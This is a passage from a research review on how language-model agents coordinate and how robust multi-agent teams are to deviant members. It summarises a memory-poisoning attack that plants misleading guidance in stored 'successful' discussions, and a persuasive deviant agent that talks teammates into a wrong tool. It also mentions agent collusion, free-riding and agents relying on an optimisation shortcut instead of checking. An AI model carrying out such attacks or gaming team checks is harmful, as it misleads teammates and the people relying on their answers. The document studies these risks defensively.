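Language models agree much better when the meaning of a hint is not arbitrary. In the game Hint-Guess, one player must point out a card in the partner's hand by showing one of their own. If no card matches exactly, people show the most similar one. They also use exclusion, since a card that clearly belongs to one option can, in the right context, rule out the others. When Hayler and colleagues paired four models with one another, the models chose the hint a person would choose in every game that required only one of exact matching, similarity or exclusion, and 94% of the time in games that required both similarity and exclusion. These agents chose each move as it came up. Agents that wrote programs in advance did poorly at the same game because they fell back on arbitrary rules such as sorting the cards.

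But a label's meaning can compete with other reasons to choose. In another game, two players had to pick the same lever. One lever was worth 1.01 points, slightly more than the others, and another was labeled "big red arrow". Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever worth more. Each choice is sensible, but the two models would fail if paired because they would pick different levers.

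Economists call an option that stands out to everyone a focal point. People asked to name the same number between 1 and 100 as a stranger, for example, often choose 1, 50 or 100. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models questions of this kind that earlier experimenters had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. If $m_j$ of $n$ players choose option $j$, the chance that two random players agree is

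$$CI = \sum_j \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

When simply told to pick an answer, the models agreed with each other more than people did. When told to coordinate with someone else, they matched people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. Asking them for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their agreement to the human level or above.

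The models did best compared with people when nobody was trying to coordinate, which suggests that much of their agreement comes from similar habits. Models from the same family also agreed more than mixed groups, which is consistent with this explanation. More reasoning did not help here either. When GPT-oss-120B deliberated at length, it often ended up choosing the first option in a randomly ordered list.

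Aharon and colleagues' results look much better for language models than those from Cat and Dog, but the games differ. A pure matching game has no safe alternative, so a player loses nothing by choosing whatever seems natural, whereas in Cat and Dog that choice means giving up 5 certain points. A model may therefore be good at guessing what others will find obvious but poor at judging when there is nothing obvious to rely on.

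### A shared definition of good coordination

Hayler and colleagues tried to improve this judgement with a coordination-friendly definition, a short set of general principles that independent developers could agree to put in their agents' prompts. Under these principles, agents should avoid any signalling convention that an equivalent one could replace, and any division of roles that the players could just as well swap, but the meaning of a light is left unspecified.

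This worked very well in Cat and Dog, where four models, each paired with itself and with the other three, scored 5 points in every game. Showing the models examples of good coordination in other games was much less reliable. The definition also reduced the failure rate in six of nine tasks for Grok 4.1 Fast and five of nine for GPT-5.2.

The definition's main weakness is that it can make agents too cautious. In a game where two agents have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it, Grok 4.1 Fast's agents stopped causing collapses but more often got stuck, each waiting for the other to go first. In a ten-round version of Cat and Dog, where partners can learn each other's signals, Grok's average fell from 95.8 points to 50 because the agents took the safe choice in every round. For agents that write programs, the definition closed the gap between self-play and cross-play in only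 two games.

The researchers also had a language model rewrite the definition repeatedly, keeping the versions that helped separately written programs work together. Under the resulting definition, which was about a third as long as the original, agents should prefer actions that are reasonable under several interpretations. It brought modest gains beyond the two games used to develop it. Both versions depend on developers agreeing on a text in advance, so a partner whose developer has not adopted it may still send signals that it expects the other agent to understand.

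### Agents that can talk

Members of most language-model groups can ask each other what a signal means, which should make conventions much less of a problem. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, examined whether agents do this. They hid a different half of a six-by-six maze from each of two agents, which had to agree on every move in free conversation. For comparison, a single agent received both half-maps and solved the maze alone.

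Nearly all of the 32 models did worse working with a copy of themselves than working alone. In one conversation between two copies of Grok-3, the first agent gave positions as row and column without saying so, and the second read them as column and row. The agents did not notice the problem at once because the start, (1,1), and the finish, (5,5), are the same in either order. The model o3, by contrast, began by defining its coordinates, stating the starting position and asking for the information it lacked.

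Agents that established such common ground did significantly better, even after controlling for model type and route length. Having a stronger model write the first few messages before a weaker one took over also closed much of the gap. Agents can therefore create a convention during a conversation, but many fail to identify the need for one. Conventions don't account for the whole drop, since agents may also misreport their maps or argue badly about the next move.

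### Mixed teams in longer games

In Hanabi, people infer more from hints than the hints literally say. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) calculated the literal risk of each play, meaning how likely the card was to fail if the player knew only the literal content of the hints and the other cards they could see. Pairs of people failed 26.2 percentage points less often than the literal risk predicted. The size of this advantage depends on the partner. When people played with three older AI programs, the literal risk of their plays was about 40% with each, but the plays failed 14.4% of the time with a program that chose hints to prompt a particular action and 34.4% with one that did not.

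Language models seem to have picked up some of these human conventions without sharing them reliably. Hayler and colleagues had models play a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and a single life. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro pointed out two cards of rank 1, one playable and the other a useless duplicate. GPT-5.2 assumed, as many experienced players do, that a partner never points at a useless card, so it played the duplicate and the game ended with a score of 0. Mismatched assumptions like this caused most failures in these games, and the coordination-friendly definition did not raise the scores.

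The most encouraging result for mixed teams comes from full-size Hanabi. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) placed one Grok-3-mini agent in teams of two to five players that were otherwise made up of o4-mini agents. Teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points out of 25, teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. In five-player games, the Grok-3-mini agent added about 1.7 points, though it took only a fifth of the turns. By contrast, Hu and colleagues' reinforcement-learning agents lost most of their points when they changed partners.

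This evidence comes from one pair of models in one setting, though, and Ramesh and colleagues call it preliminary. Their agents also shared a detailed prompt format, which independently developed agents probably would not. A team that lost its last life kept its points, whereas it would usually score zero in research on unfamiliar partners. Clashing conventions typically lead to wrongly played cards and lost lives, so this scoring rule may understate the harm they cause.

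The language-model teams may also have depended less on shared conventions. A team can only reach 24 points if its hints carry much more than their literal meaning, and a partner that reads them differently can then ruin the game. Teams that score 11 to 15 points may rely more on what the hints literally say, which any competent partner understands. If so, a stronger language-model team with more elaborate conventions could be more fragile. But the best reinforcement-learning methods designed for unfamiliar partners now exceed 24 points, so high scores and compatibility can go together.

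*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tests both kinds of team in the same environment, a survival world called ALEM where three agents explore, gather materials, build and fight. Some tasks require two or three agents to act at the same time, and others require one agent to finish what another has just begun. The researchers report separately the share of available reward a team earned from these joint tasks and from ordinary ones.

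In the hardest setting, a team of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents earned 17.5% of the joint-task reward, about the same as the best co-trained team after a billion training steps (17.6%). The average over all 13 language models was 6.9%. Without messages, the Gemini team's share fell to 5.3%. The agents in each language-model team all ran the same model, and the co-trained agents played with their usual partners, so these results don't show how well either kind of agent works with unfamiliar partners.

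Tessera and colleagues also combined different language models in six teams. They compared each mixed team's results with the average of its three models' results in single-model teams. All six mixed teams did worse on joint tasks, by an average of 3.3 percentage points, while their share of the ordinary reward was 1.1 points higher. The researchers suggest that the agents may have had trouble aligning how they communicated and planned.

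Differences in ability could produce the same pattern without any clash of conventions. Suppose three models do their part in a joint task with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, independently of their partners. If the task needs all three agents, a mixed team succeeds with probability $abc$, and the average for the three single-model teams is never lower:

$$\frac{a^3+b^3+c^3}{3} \ge abc.$$

For example, if three models succeed at their parts of a joint task with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the single-model teams succeed 49.5% of the time on average, and the mixed team 24.3%. In ordinary tasks, a team gets the reward if any one member succeeds, so a strong member can make up for weak ones and the mixed team tends to beat the single-model average. Results also depended on roles. One team earned 5.0% of the joint-task reward with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6% after the three models changed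 roles, compared with a baseline of 11.9%. The experiment therefore shows that mixing models lowers reward in joint tasks, but not how much of the drop comes from conventions.

Language-model agents follow conventions with unfamiliar partners that want to cooperate, but these conventions are looser than those of a co-trained team. In the longer games, mixing models hurt performance much less than changing partners did for Hu and colleagues' Hanabi agents. Severe failures occurred mainly where an agent had to rely on an arbitrary code and could not ask what it meant.

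None of these tests included a partner that wanted the team to fail. For example, removing the wall in Cat and Dog is safe only because Bob wants to guess correctly. A hostile Bob would look at the cat and say "dog", leaving the pair with −15 points, a worse result than any misread signal would produce. With such a partner, Alice's best move is to bail out at the start and take the single point.

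## Shared memory, repeated interaction and joint training

Language-model agents in a new group have no shared history to depend on, but many groups work together for longer and can develop habits or build up a record of what has worked. Some developers also train several language models together. Shared history and joint training make a group more like a co-trained team, and may bring back some of that team's fragility.

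### Conventions that form through interaction

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether language-model agents develop conventions when nobody coordinates them. The agents played the naming game, in which two random members of a group of 24 meet and each picks a name from the same list of ten letters without knowing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt lists the choices and points from its last five meetings. The prompt describes a game with one other player but does not mention a wider group.

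For each of the four models, groups settled on a single name. Three of the models did so within about 15 rounds, and Llama-2-70b-Chat, the least advanced, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

A version with only two names, Q and M, shows how this happens. Llama-3.1-70B agents repeated their name 99.4% of the time if it matched their partner's in their first meeting, and switched 97.3% of the time if it didn't. A name that happens to be slightly more common therefore produces more matches and spreads further.

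Agents with no memory chose Q and M about equally often, yet all 40 groups of Llama-3.1-70B agents settled on M. The preference came from how the agents responded to their early meetings. An agent that had tried M and then Q without matching its partner went back to M 84.8% of the time, but one that had tried Q and then M without a match went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. Testing one agent on its own would not have revealed which convention the group would adopt.

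Flint Ashery and colleagues then started groups in full agreement on one name and added agents that always used the other. The table shows how many of these committed agents it took to convert the whole group. The stronger convention is the name that groups adopt more often when they start from scratch.

| Model | Group size | To overturn the weaker convention | To overturn the stronger convention |
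|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-2-70b | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

Llama-3.1-70B groups abandoned the weaker convention without any committed agents. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold for change was a committed minority of about 25%. The Llama-3-70B agents remembered only three meetings and played under a different time limit, so their results are not strictly comparable with the others. All four models are now old, and newer ones may have quite different thresholds.

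If a co-trained team with frozen policies had learned to say M, its members would keep saying M, and every meeting with a committed agent would fail. Language-model agents keep their convention in the prompt, where new experience can replace it. This lets them recover from a change that would permanently disrupt a co-trained team, but it also lets a committed minority impose its convention on the others. In the naming game this does little lasting harm, because any name works equally well once the group agrees on it. A minority that promoted a harmful habit could do more damage, although agents might resist a habit that lowered their scores.

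Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models may have recognized a well-known game from their training data and reproduced its result. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models do recognize a coordination game but mistake it for one with a single partner. With a single partner, the best plan is to keep using the first name that worked, and a group whose members did this rigidly would never agree. A memorized result also wouldn't explain how a minority can overturn an established convention. This is a good answer for the group's behaviour, though the models may still have learned from text to repeat whatever worked last time. Wherever that habit came from, others can change it, which is what matters for a team with a deviant member.

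A habit can also persist after one of the agents that formed it is replaced. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), collusion between two GPT-6-Luna agents returned in 24 of 30 runs when the researchers replaced one agent, compared with 6 of 15 when they replaced both.

### A record of past successes

Some systems store the discussions in which a team solved a task and show them to the agents when a similar task comes up. Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, studied how a malicious member can exploit such a memory. In their experiments, three agents discussed multiple-choice questions for two rounds and then voted. The malicious member helped the team answer earlier questions correctly but also left misleading guidance in the discussion, and the system stored the discussion, including this guidance, as a success. When a related question came up later,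 the agents could receive the guidance with the rest of the record.

An attack succeeded if it made the team give the attacker's chosen wrong answer to a question it would otherwise have answered correctly. The table gives the success rates against teams of Gemma4-31B agents on three question sets covering reasoning, common misconceptions and medicine. The basic memory gave agents whole past discussions, whereas the managed memory selected and organized past experience before giving it to them.

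| How the misleading claim reached the team | Basic memory | Managed memory |
|---|---|---|
| Existing attacks within the discussion | 1.2–8.9% | 0–7.6% |
| The same guidance stated directly, with no record | 2.1–7.6% | 3.2–6.3% |
| Record alone, attacker absent | 48.8–64.6% | 15.3–19.0% |
| Record, with the attacker present to point to it | 87.8–92.6% | 49.4–53.2% |

The agents rejected the guidance when a teammate stated it but often accepted it when it came from their own records. In the runs without the attacker, an honest agent took its place, so all three agents were honest and the whole loss came from honest agents changing their answers. When the attacker was present, it held one of the three votes and needed to persuade only one other agent.

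Ahn and Chang also measured the probability the agents gave each answer before writing any reasoning. With the misleading record in their input, the agents gave the attacker's answer a probability of 0.61 before reading anything from the attacker in the current discussion. When the attacker made the claim directly, they gave it only 0.03 after reading the message. In one case with another model, GPT-5.4 nano, an honest agent correctly calculated a price of $4,210.78 but then chose $4,738.42 because that was the recommendation in the record.

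A trusted history like this works much like a learned convention. A co-trained team is rewarded for its joint action, so training can reinforce any habit that accompanied success, whether or not it helped. A memory of successful tasks has the same problem, because it stores the whole discussion as part of a success when only the final answer was shown to be correct. The agents later follow the memory's guidance because of its source, much as a Hanabi agent plays a card because the hint has always meant "play". The main difference is that developers can read and delete a written record, whereas a convention in a network's weights is hard to find and may take retraining to remove.

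Agents can also check a record against their own reasoning, but not reliably. With the basic memory, the attack on GPT-5.4 nano succeeded on 32.5% of the reasoning questions and about 79% of the others, presumably because agents can work out the answer to a reasoning question themselves. Against Gemma4-31B, the attack succeeded on 87.8% of the same reasoning questions, perhaps partly because the model's thinking mode was off. A separate model that audited the discussions afterwards reduced the success rates against GPT-5.4 nano by 12 to 34 percentage points.

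These rates probably overstate the danger to most deployed systems. The attacker knew in advance which question was coming and had ten earlier questions to prepare. The basic memory kept only discussions whose answers matched an answer key, and the prompt described them to the agents as verified successes. The agents therefore had more reason to trust the record than agents in a system that cannot check its own results.

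### Training several language models as a team

*LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats a group of language models as a Dec-POMDP, the same framework researchers use for co-trained teams. An agent's observation is its prompt, its action is a complete written response, and all the agents receive one reward for their combined work.

Standard CTDE methods train a network to estimate the value of joint behaviour, which scales poorly when an action can be any text. The researchers' algorithm, MAGRPO, compares several attempts at the same task instead. Each agent writes $G$ responses, which the program combines into $G$ joint answers. If joint answer $g$ earns a total reward of $R^{(g)}$, its advantage in a one-turn task is

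$$\hat{A}^{(g)} = R^{(g)} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R^{(j)}.$$

As in MAPPO, a positive advantage makes each agent's part of the answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose four joint answers score 8, 6, 5 and 1 points. The average is 5, so their advantages are 3, 1, 0 and −4. If the 6-point answer consists of one excellent text and one poor one, training makes both more likely, because both agents receive the same advantage. An agent can therefore keep making weak contributions as long as a strong partner makes up for them.

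In one experiment, two small Qwen3-1.7B agents summarized the same Reddit post, one briefly and the other in detail, without seeing each other's text. The reward depended on the summaries' lengths and length ratio, the similarity of their vocabulary, and their use of transition words. After training, the pair scored 94.5 out of 100, up from 23.2. When the untrained models could read each other's summaries and revise their own, they scored only 22.3 and took twice as long.

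Much of the gain came from the length score, which rose from 25.9 to 98.7. An agent that can't see its partner's summary can get the length ratio right only if the length of that summary is predictable. Training thus appears to have taught the agents to rely on fixed expectations about each other instead of conversation. This is efficient, but it creates the same kind of dependence as the fixed division of landmarks in Matiisen and colleagues' teams.

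The Chinese company Moonshot describes a more limited form of team training in its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026). An orchestrator divides a task among subagents, which are frozen earlier versions of the model, and reinforcement learning changes only the orchestrator. Moonshot avoided training the orchestrator and subagents together because it expected the training to be unstable and could not tell from the final result which agent deserved the credit. A subagent may make a mistake on a task that the team gets right, or do good work on one that the team gets wrong.

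Moonshot at first rewarded the orchestrator for starting subagents, in addition to the reward for the task itself, because the orchestrator otherwise tended to do everything alone. It also rewarded completed subtasks, so that the orchestrator would not start subagents without giving them useful work. Moonshot reduced both extra rewards to zero over the course of training.

In this design, only the orchestrator learns, so the subagents can't develop private conventions with it. The orchestrator can still come to rely on how they behave, since their reports are part of its training environment. It was trained with small subagents first and larger ones later, so its partners varied in ability, but none were hostile. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, reports that Kimi K2.5 was the only industrial system it covered whose developer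 had disclosed training the orchestrator with reinforcement learning. The survey also notes that Moonshot raised the maximum number of subagents from 100 in K2.5 to 300 in K2.6.

### What agents learn to do for each other

A team can protect itself against errors by having its members check each other's work, but checking takes effort and mostly benefits someone else. Malenfant (2026) built a game around this problem in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Two agents each choose from a set of options whose values are visible, but one option in each set is secretly unsafe. Only an agent's partner can find out which one, and to do so the partner incurs a fee $k$ and gives up a task of its own worth 0.35 points. The partner can then post a warning. The team succeeds if both agents choose their best safe option.

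In one experiment, Malenfant fixed the other agent's behaviour and varied the share $\alpha$ of the team's reward that went to the agent under test. With the values used, checking pays off for this agent only if

$$\alpha > 0.35 + k,$$

although it benefits the team even when $\alpha$ is lower. GPT-5.6 Sol followed this boundary closely, checking in none of the decisions just below it and in all of those just above. Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra also had thresholds close to the boundary, but Claude Fable 5 checked in 97.9% of the cases where checking cost it more than it gained. All of them understood the payoffs almost perfectly. Whether an agent makes checks that mostly benefit its teammates therefore depends on the model and on how its prompt distributes the reward, even without any joint training.

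Malenfant then used an automatic method to rewrite the agents' prompts to raise the game score. With Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while checking fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In these games, the option with the highest visible value was always unsafe, so the agents could succeed by avoiding it without checking anything. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern, and to zero when the option with the lowest value was the unsafe one.

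The failure has the same form as in co-trained teams, although the optimization changed only the prompts, not the models' weights, and the team failed because the task changed, not because a partner deviated. The agents came to rely on a shortcut that always worked during optimization instead of information they could have obtained from each other, and the perfect team score did not reveal this. Malenfant also tried a method that rewards a check according to how much it changes the outcome. Agents optimized this way kept checking under all three arrangements, but the smaller open models often failed to use the warnings well.

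Agents with separate rewards can learn to exploit each other. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models on games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but both do better if both cooperate. With standard reinforcement learning, every model learned to play greedily. The trained agents could then exploit advanced closed models, even though those models had never trained with them.

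The researchers also tried Advantage Alignment, which replaces an agent's usual advantage at time $t$ with

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k,$$

where $A^1$ is the agent's own advantage, $A^2$ is the other player's, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$ sets the weight of the added term. If the agent has done better than expected so far, the sum is positive and training favours actions that also help the other player. If it has done worse, training favours actions that hurt the other player. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way learned tit-for-tat, which means they cooperated with a partner that cooperated and retaliated against one that didn't. In a negotiation game with messages, they also cooperated with cooperative partners and resisted greedy ones.

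The players in these games have partly conflicting goals, so they are not strictly a team. Members of a team trained on a single shared reward have no reason to learn retaliation, because a loss for one member is a loss for all. They may therefore lack the response they would need against a hostile teammate.

### Changing a partner after joint training

*TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned teams of small language models that take turns in a shared conversation, training one agent at a time. When one agent changes, the others face conversations that differ from those they trained on. The paper's performance guarantee includes a penalty that grows with the square of the number of agents if they all learn from conversations recorded before the round of updates began. Recording new conversations after every update reduces that growth to linear.

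The researchers also tested replacing one team member with a different model. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a direct replacement lowered the team's performance by 18%, and the team recovered gradually once training resumed. Training the new model to resemble the old member before it joined largely avoided the drop. The 18% drop is far smaller than the one Hu and colleagues' Hanabi agents showed with new partners, and some of it may reflect the new model's ability rather than disrupted coordination.

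Xie and colleagues' mathematics also shows why a hostile replacement is a different matter. Let $\pi$ be the old team, $\pi'$ the team after the change, and $f$ any bounded quantity that depends on the state of the conversation. The average value of $f$ changes by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D(\pi \,\|\, \pi')}\;\lVert f \rVert_\infty,$$

where $D$ measures how far the new member's messages depart from those of the old one, and $\lVert f \rVert_\infty$ is the largest absolute value $f$ can take. The average can never change by more than twice this value. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound exceeds that limit once $D$ is greater than about 0.025, so it offers protection only against very small changes in behaviour. A hostile member would normally depart from the old one by much more.

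Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, trace failures with new partners partly to free-riding. If effort is costly, an agent may learn to leave the work to its partner, and it then does badly with one that contributes less. Their method trains each agent as if an imaginary opponent could change the partner's behaviour for the worse:

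$$U_i^{\tau} = \inf_{p}\Big[\,U_i(x_i, p) + \tfrac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(p, x_{-i})\Big].$$

Here $x_i$ is the agent's own strategy, $x_{-i}$ the partner's actual strategy and $p$ the altered one. The last term penalizes large alterations. A higher $\tau$ weakens this penalty, so the agent has to prepare for worse partners. For a free-rider, the worst case is a partner that stops working, which gives the free-rider a reason to contribute. In a small experiment with language models trained to debate together, this method did better than standard training both with unfamiliar partners and with an unreliable partner that had received no training.

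Joint training does not always make an agent depend on a trained partner. In *PROVE* (2026), when agents from trained pairs worked with an untrained partner, they accepted work without checking the evidence in 8.5% of cases, compared with 72.5% for two untrained agents.

None of these replacement partners was trying to make the team fail. No published experiment appears to have put a hostile member into a team of language models trained together, although this would be the most direct test of whether the fragility of co-trained teams carries over. The test would compare two teams built from the same language models, one trained together and one not, and measure the further damage that the same hostile agent causes in each. If the damage were greater in the jointly trained team, joint training would be the likely cause, because both teams would use the same models and communicate in natural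 language.

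## How one agent's messages change the others' beliefs

A deviant agent can usually mislead a co-trained teammate only through signals whose meaning the teammate learned in training, such as a badly timed hint in Hanabi. A language-model agent treats what its teammates write as evidence about the task, so a deviant may also be able to mislead it with claims it was never trained to respond to.

In one experiment, six Gemini 3 Flash agents had to choose a tool for sending a text message and checking the balance of an SMS account. The right tool was called SMS_v2, and all five honest agents chose it at first. The sixth agent insisted on petFood, arguing that the obvious name was a trap and that petFood was the SMS tool's real internal name. One honest agent switched to petFood in the first round of discussion, and the other four switched in the second. All five still agreed on petFood when the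 discussion ended after ten rounds.

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from sociology to explain how a single agent can persuade a whole group.

### A model of how opinions spread

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published the model in 1990 to describe how people's opinions change when they influence each other. Each agent $i$ has an initial belief $s_i$, formed before it reads any messages, and a belief $b_i(t)$ after round $t$. Both are lists of probabilities, one for each possible answer. In every round, the agent's new belief is a weighted average:

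$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\alpha_i\, b_i(t) + (1-\gamma_i)(1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t).$$

Agent $i$'s attachment to its initial belief, $\gamma_i$, is the weight it gives that belief. Its inertia, $\alpha_i$, is the fraction of the remaining weight it gives to its belief from the previous round. The rest goes to its peers and is divided among them by the trust weights $w_{ij}$, which add up to 1. For example, if $\gamma_i$ is 1/3 and $\alpha_i$ is 1/2, the initial belief, the previous belief and the peers together each get a weight of one third.

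Once beliefs have stopped changing, $b_i(t+1)$ equals $b_i(t)$, and the equation becomes

$$b_i^* = (1-\psi_i)\, s_i + \psi_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j^*, \qquad \psi_i = \frac{(1-\gamma_i)(1-\alpha_i)}{1-(1-\gamma_i)\alpha_i}.$$

Here $\psi_i$ is the agent's susceptibility, the weight it gives to its peers' opinions relative to its own initial judgement. In the example with equal thirds, $\psi_i$ is 0.5, because the previous belief drops out and the other two terms have equal weight.

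Agents with no attachment to their initial belief ($\gamma_i = 0$) have a susceptibility of 1. If all the honest agents are like this and one member never changes its belief, they all end up sharing that member's belief. Each round moves them closer to it, and nothing pulls them back. Low trust in that member slows this process but doesn't prevent it.

The outcome changes when agents keep some attachment to their initial beliefs. The further an agent moves from its initial belief, the more strongly that belief pulls it back, until the pull balances the influence of the other agents. Its final opinion is then a weighted average in which every member's initial belief has a nonzero weight. The table shows this for three honest agents and one deviant that never changes its belief, all of whom read each other's messages. The honest agents have an inertia of 1/2, trust their three peers equally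 and initially give the deviant's answer a probability of 0.

| Attachment to initial belief | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 1 |
| One third | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A complete takeover therefore happens only in the long run, and a debate of two or three rounds may end well before it. But agents with no attachment to their initial beliefs are at risk even when no member of the group is hostile. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that language models slightly distort beliefs when they put them into words, each model in its own way. In groups of agents with no such attachment, these distortions could add up to a confident wrong consensus, whereas agents anchored to their initial beliefs dampened most of them.

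### The deviant's share of the group's opinion

Abedini and colleagues measure a deviant's power by its share of the group's final opinion, which is the weight of its initial belief in the average of all members' final beliefs. This share depends on who can read whose messages. In a fully connected group, every agent reads all the others' messages. In a star, a central agent (the hub) exchanges messages with all the other agents (the leaves), which read only the hub's messages.

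Take four agents, one of them an immovable deviant, with a susceptibility of 0.5 and equal trust in all peers. In the fully connected group, let $x$ be an honest agent's final belief in the deviant's answer. One third of its trust goes to the deviant, whose belief is 1, and two thirds to the other two honest agents, whose belief by symmetry is also $x$:

$$x = 0.5\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot x\right) = \tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{x}{3}, \quad\text{so}\quad x = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

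The average over all four agents, which is the deviant's share, is

$$\frac{1 + 3\cdot\tfrac{1}{4}}{4} = 0.4375.$$

The same method gives the results for the star.

| Position of the deviant | Honest agents' final belief in its answer | Deviant's share |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.5 each | 0.625 |
| Fully connected group | 0.25 each | 0.4375 |
| Leaf of a star | 0.2 for the hub, 0.1 for the other leaves | 0.35 |

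These shares include 0.25 for the deviant's own opinion, which would be part of the average even if it influenced no other agent. The deviant's influence on the others adds 0.375 when it is at the hub, 0.1875 when it is in the connected group and 0.10 when it is at a leaf.

A gradual change in belief can produce a sudden change in the group's decision. If there are only two options, all three honest agents in the connected group would still vote correctly, even though each has a belief of 0.25 in the wrong one. With the deviant at the hub, the honest agents are exactly undecided, and a slightly higher susceptibility would switch all of their votes to the wrong option at once.

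Adding honest agents reduces the deviant's share much more in the connected group than in a star with the deviant at the hub. With eight agents and the other values unchanged, the share falls to about 0.23 in the connected group but only to 0.56 at the hub. A deviant at the hub keeps a share at least as large as the leaves' susceptibility, however many leaves there are, because the leaves never hear from each other directly.

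### Testing the model on language models

Abedini and colleagues tested these predictions with six language models on 200 multiple-choice questions, 100 on commonsense and 100 on which tool suited a request. In most tests, groups of six agents discussed each question for ten rounds and reported their beliefs as probabilities after every round. The deviant received a randomly chosen wrong answer, with instructions to defend it as its own view and rebut the others.

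The researchers then fitted the model's parameters to the reported beliefs. Across models and tasks, the average $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit, ranged from 0.851 to 0.982. When they fitted only the beliefs up to round 7 and predicted the last three rounds, it ranged from 0.766 to 0.968. Beliefs have often settled by round 7, so a forecast of no further change might also do well on this second test.

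Abedini and colleagues measured the attack success rate on questions that the honest agents all got right when no deviant was present. The rate is the share of honest agents that began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. It averaged 0.65 with the deviant at the hub of a star, 0.33 in fully connected groups and 0.24 with the deviant at a leaf of a star, which is the order the model predicts. Many systems with an orchestrator are stars, with the orchestrator at the hub.

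The averages hide large differences between language models. The table gives attack success, averaged over the two tasks, when the researchers told the honest agents to be very agreeable and when they told them to be moderately agreeable.

| Model | Hub, very agreeable | Hub, moderately agreeable | Connected, very agreeable | Connected, moderately agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
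| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

Ministral-3-14B, the smallest of the six models, was about equally vulnerable under every prompt. With GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 mini, very agreeable agents in connected groups resisted the deviant better than moderately agreeable ones. This is more surprising, because in the Friedkin-Johnsen model higher susceptibility always increases the deviant's share. A plausible explanation is that very agreeable agents go along with the majority, and in a connected group of six, four of an honest agent's five peers are also honest. When the deviant was at the hub, the same agents heard only from the deviant and nearly always gave in. Their trust weights therefore seem to depend on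 how many peers support an answer, whereas the basic model keeps them fixed.

### How much of the fit comes from the set-up

The agents' prompts came close to describing the model's equation, although the agents did not use it to calculate their beliefs. Very agreeable agents were instructed to shift their beliefs by 70 to 80% when a peer gave any reasoning at all, and moderately agreeable ones by 30 to 40% when a peer revealed a real flaw in their argument. A model of weighted averages should fit agents that have been told to average, so the high $R^2$ values may partly measure how well the agents followed instructions. The effect of the deviant's position is stronger evidence, because the prompts did not describe how the group was arranged.

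The fits also rely on probabilities that the agents wrote down, which need not match how strongly a model favours an answer. Attack success does not have this problem because it counts final answers. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) avoided self-reports by reading the probabilities that six small models assigned to each option before and after they saw repeated wrong claims. When a model abandoned a correct answer, it gave its new, wrong answer an average probability of 0.92. The models' preferences had really changed, often in one large step.

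The deviant was prompted to defend a wrong answer picked at random. Another wrong answer might have been easier to argue for, and an attacker that optimized its messages could be more persuasive. But the tasks gave honest agents little to check the deviant's claims against. The tool questions listed the tools' names without descriptions, so no agent could look up what petFood did. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a deviant would succeed when teammates can run the code or redo the calculation.

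A follow-up, *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026), also models a group's answer as a weighted mix of its members' initial beliefs, but lets the weights vary with the question. A member could then be influential on one topic and not on another, which a single set of trust weights can't represent.

### Weighting messages by trust

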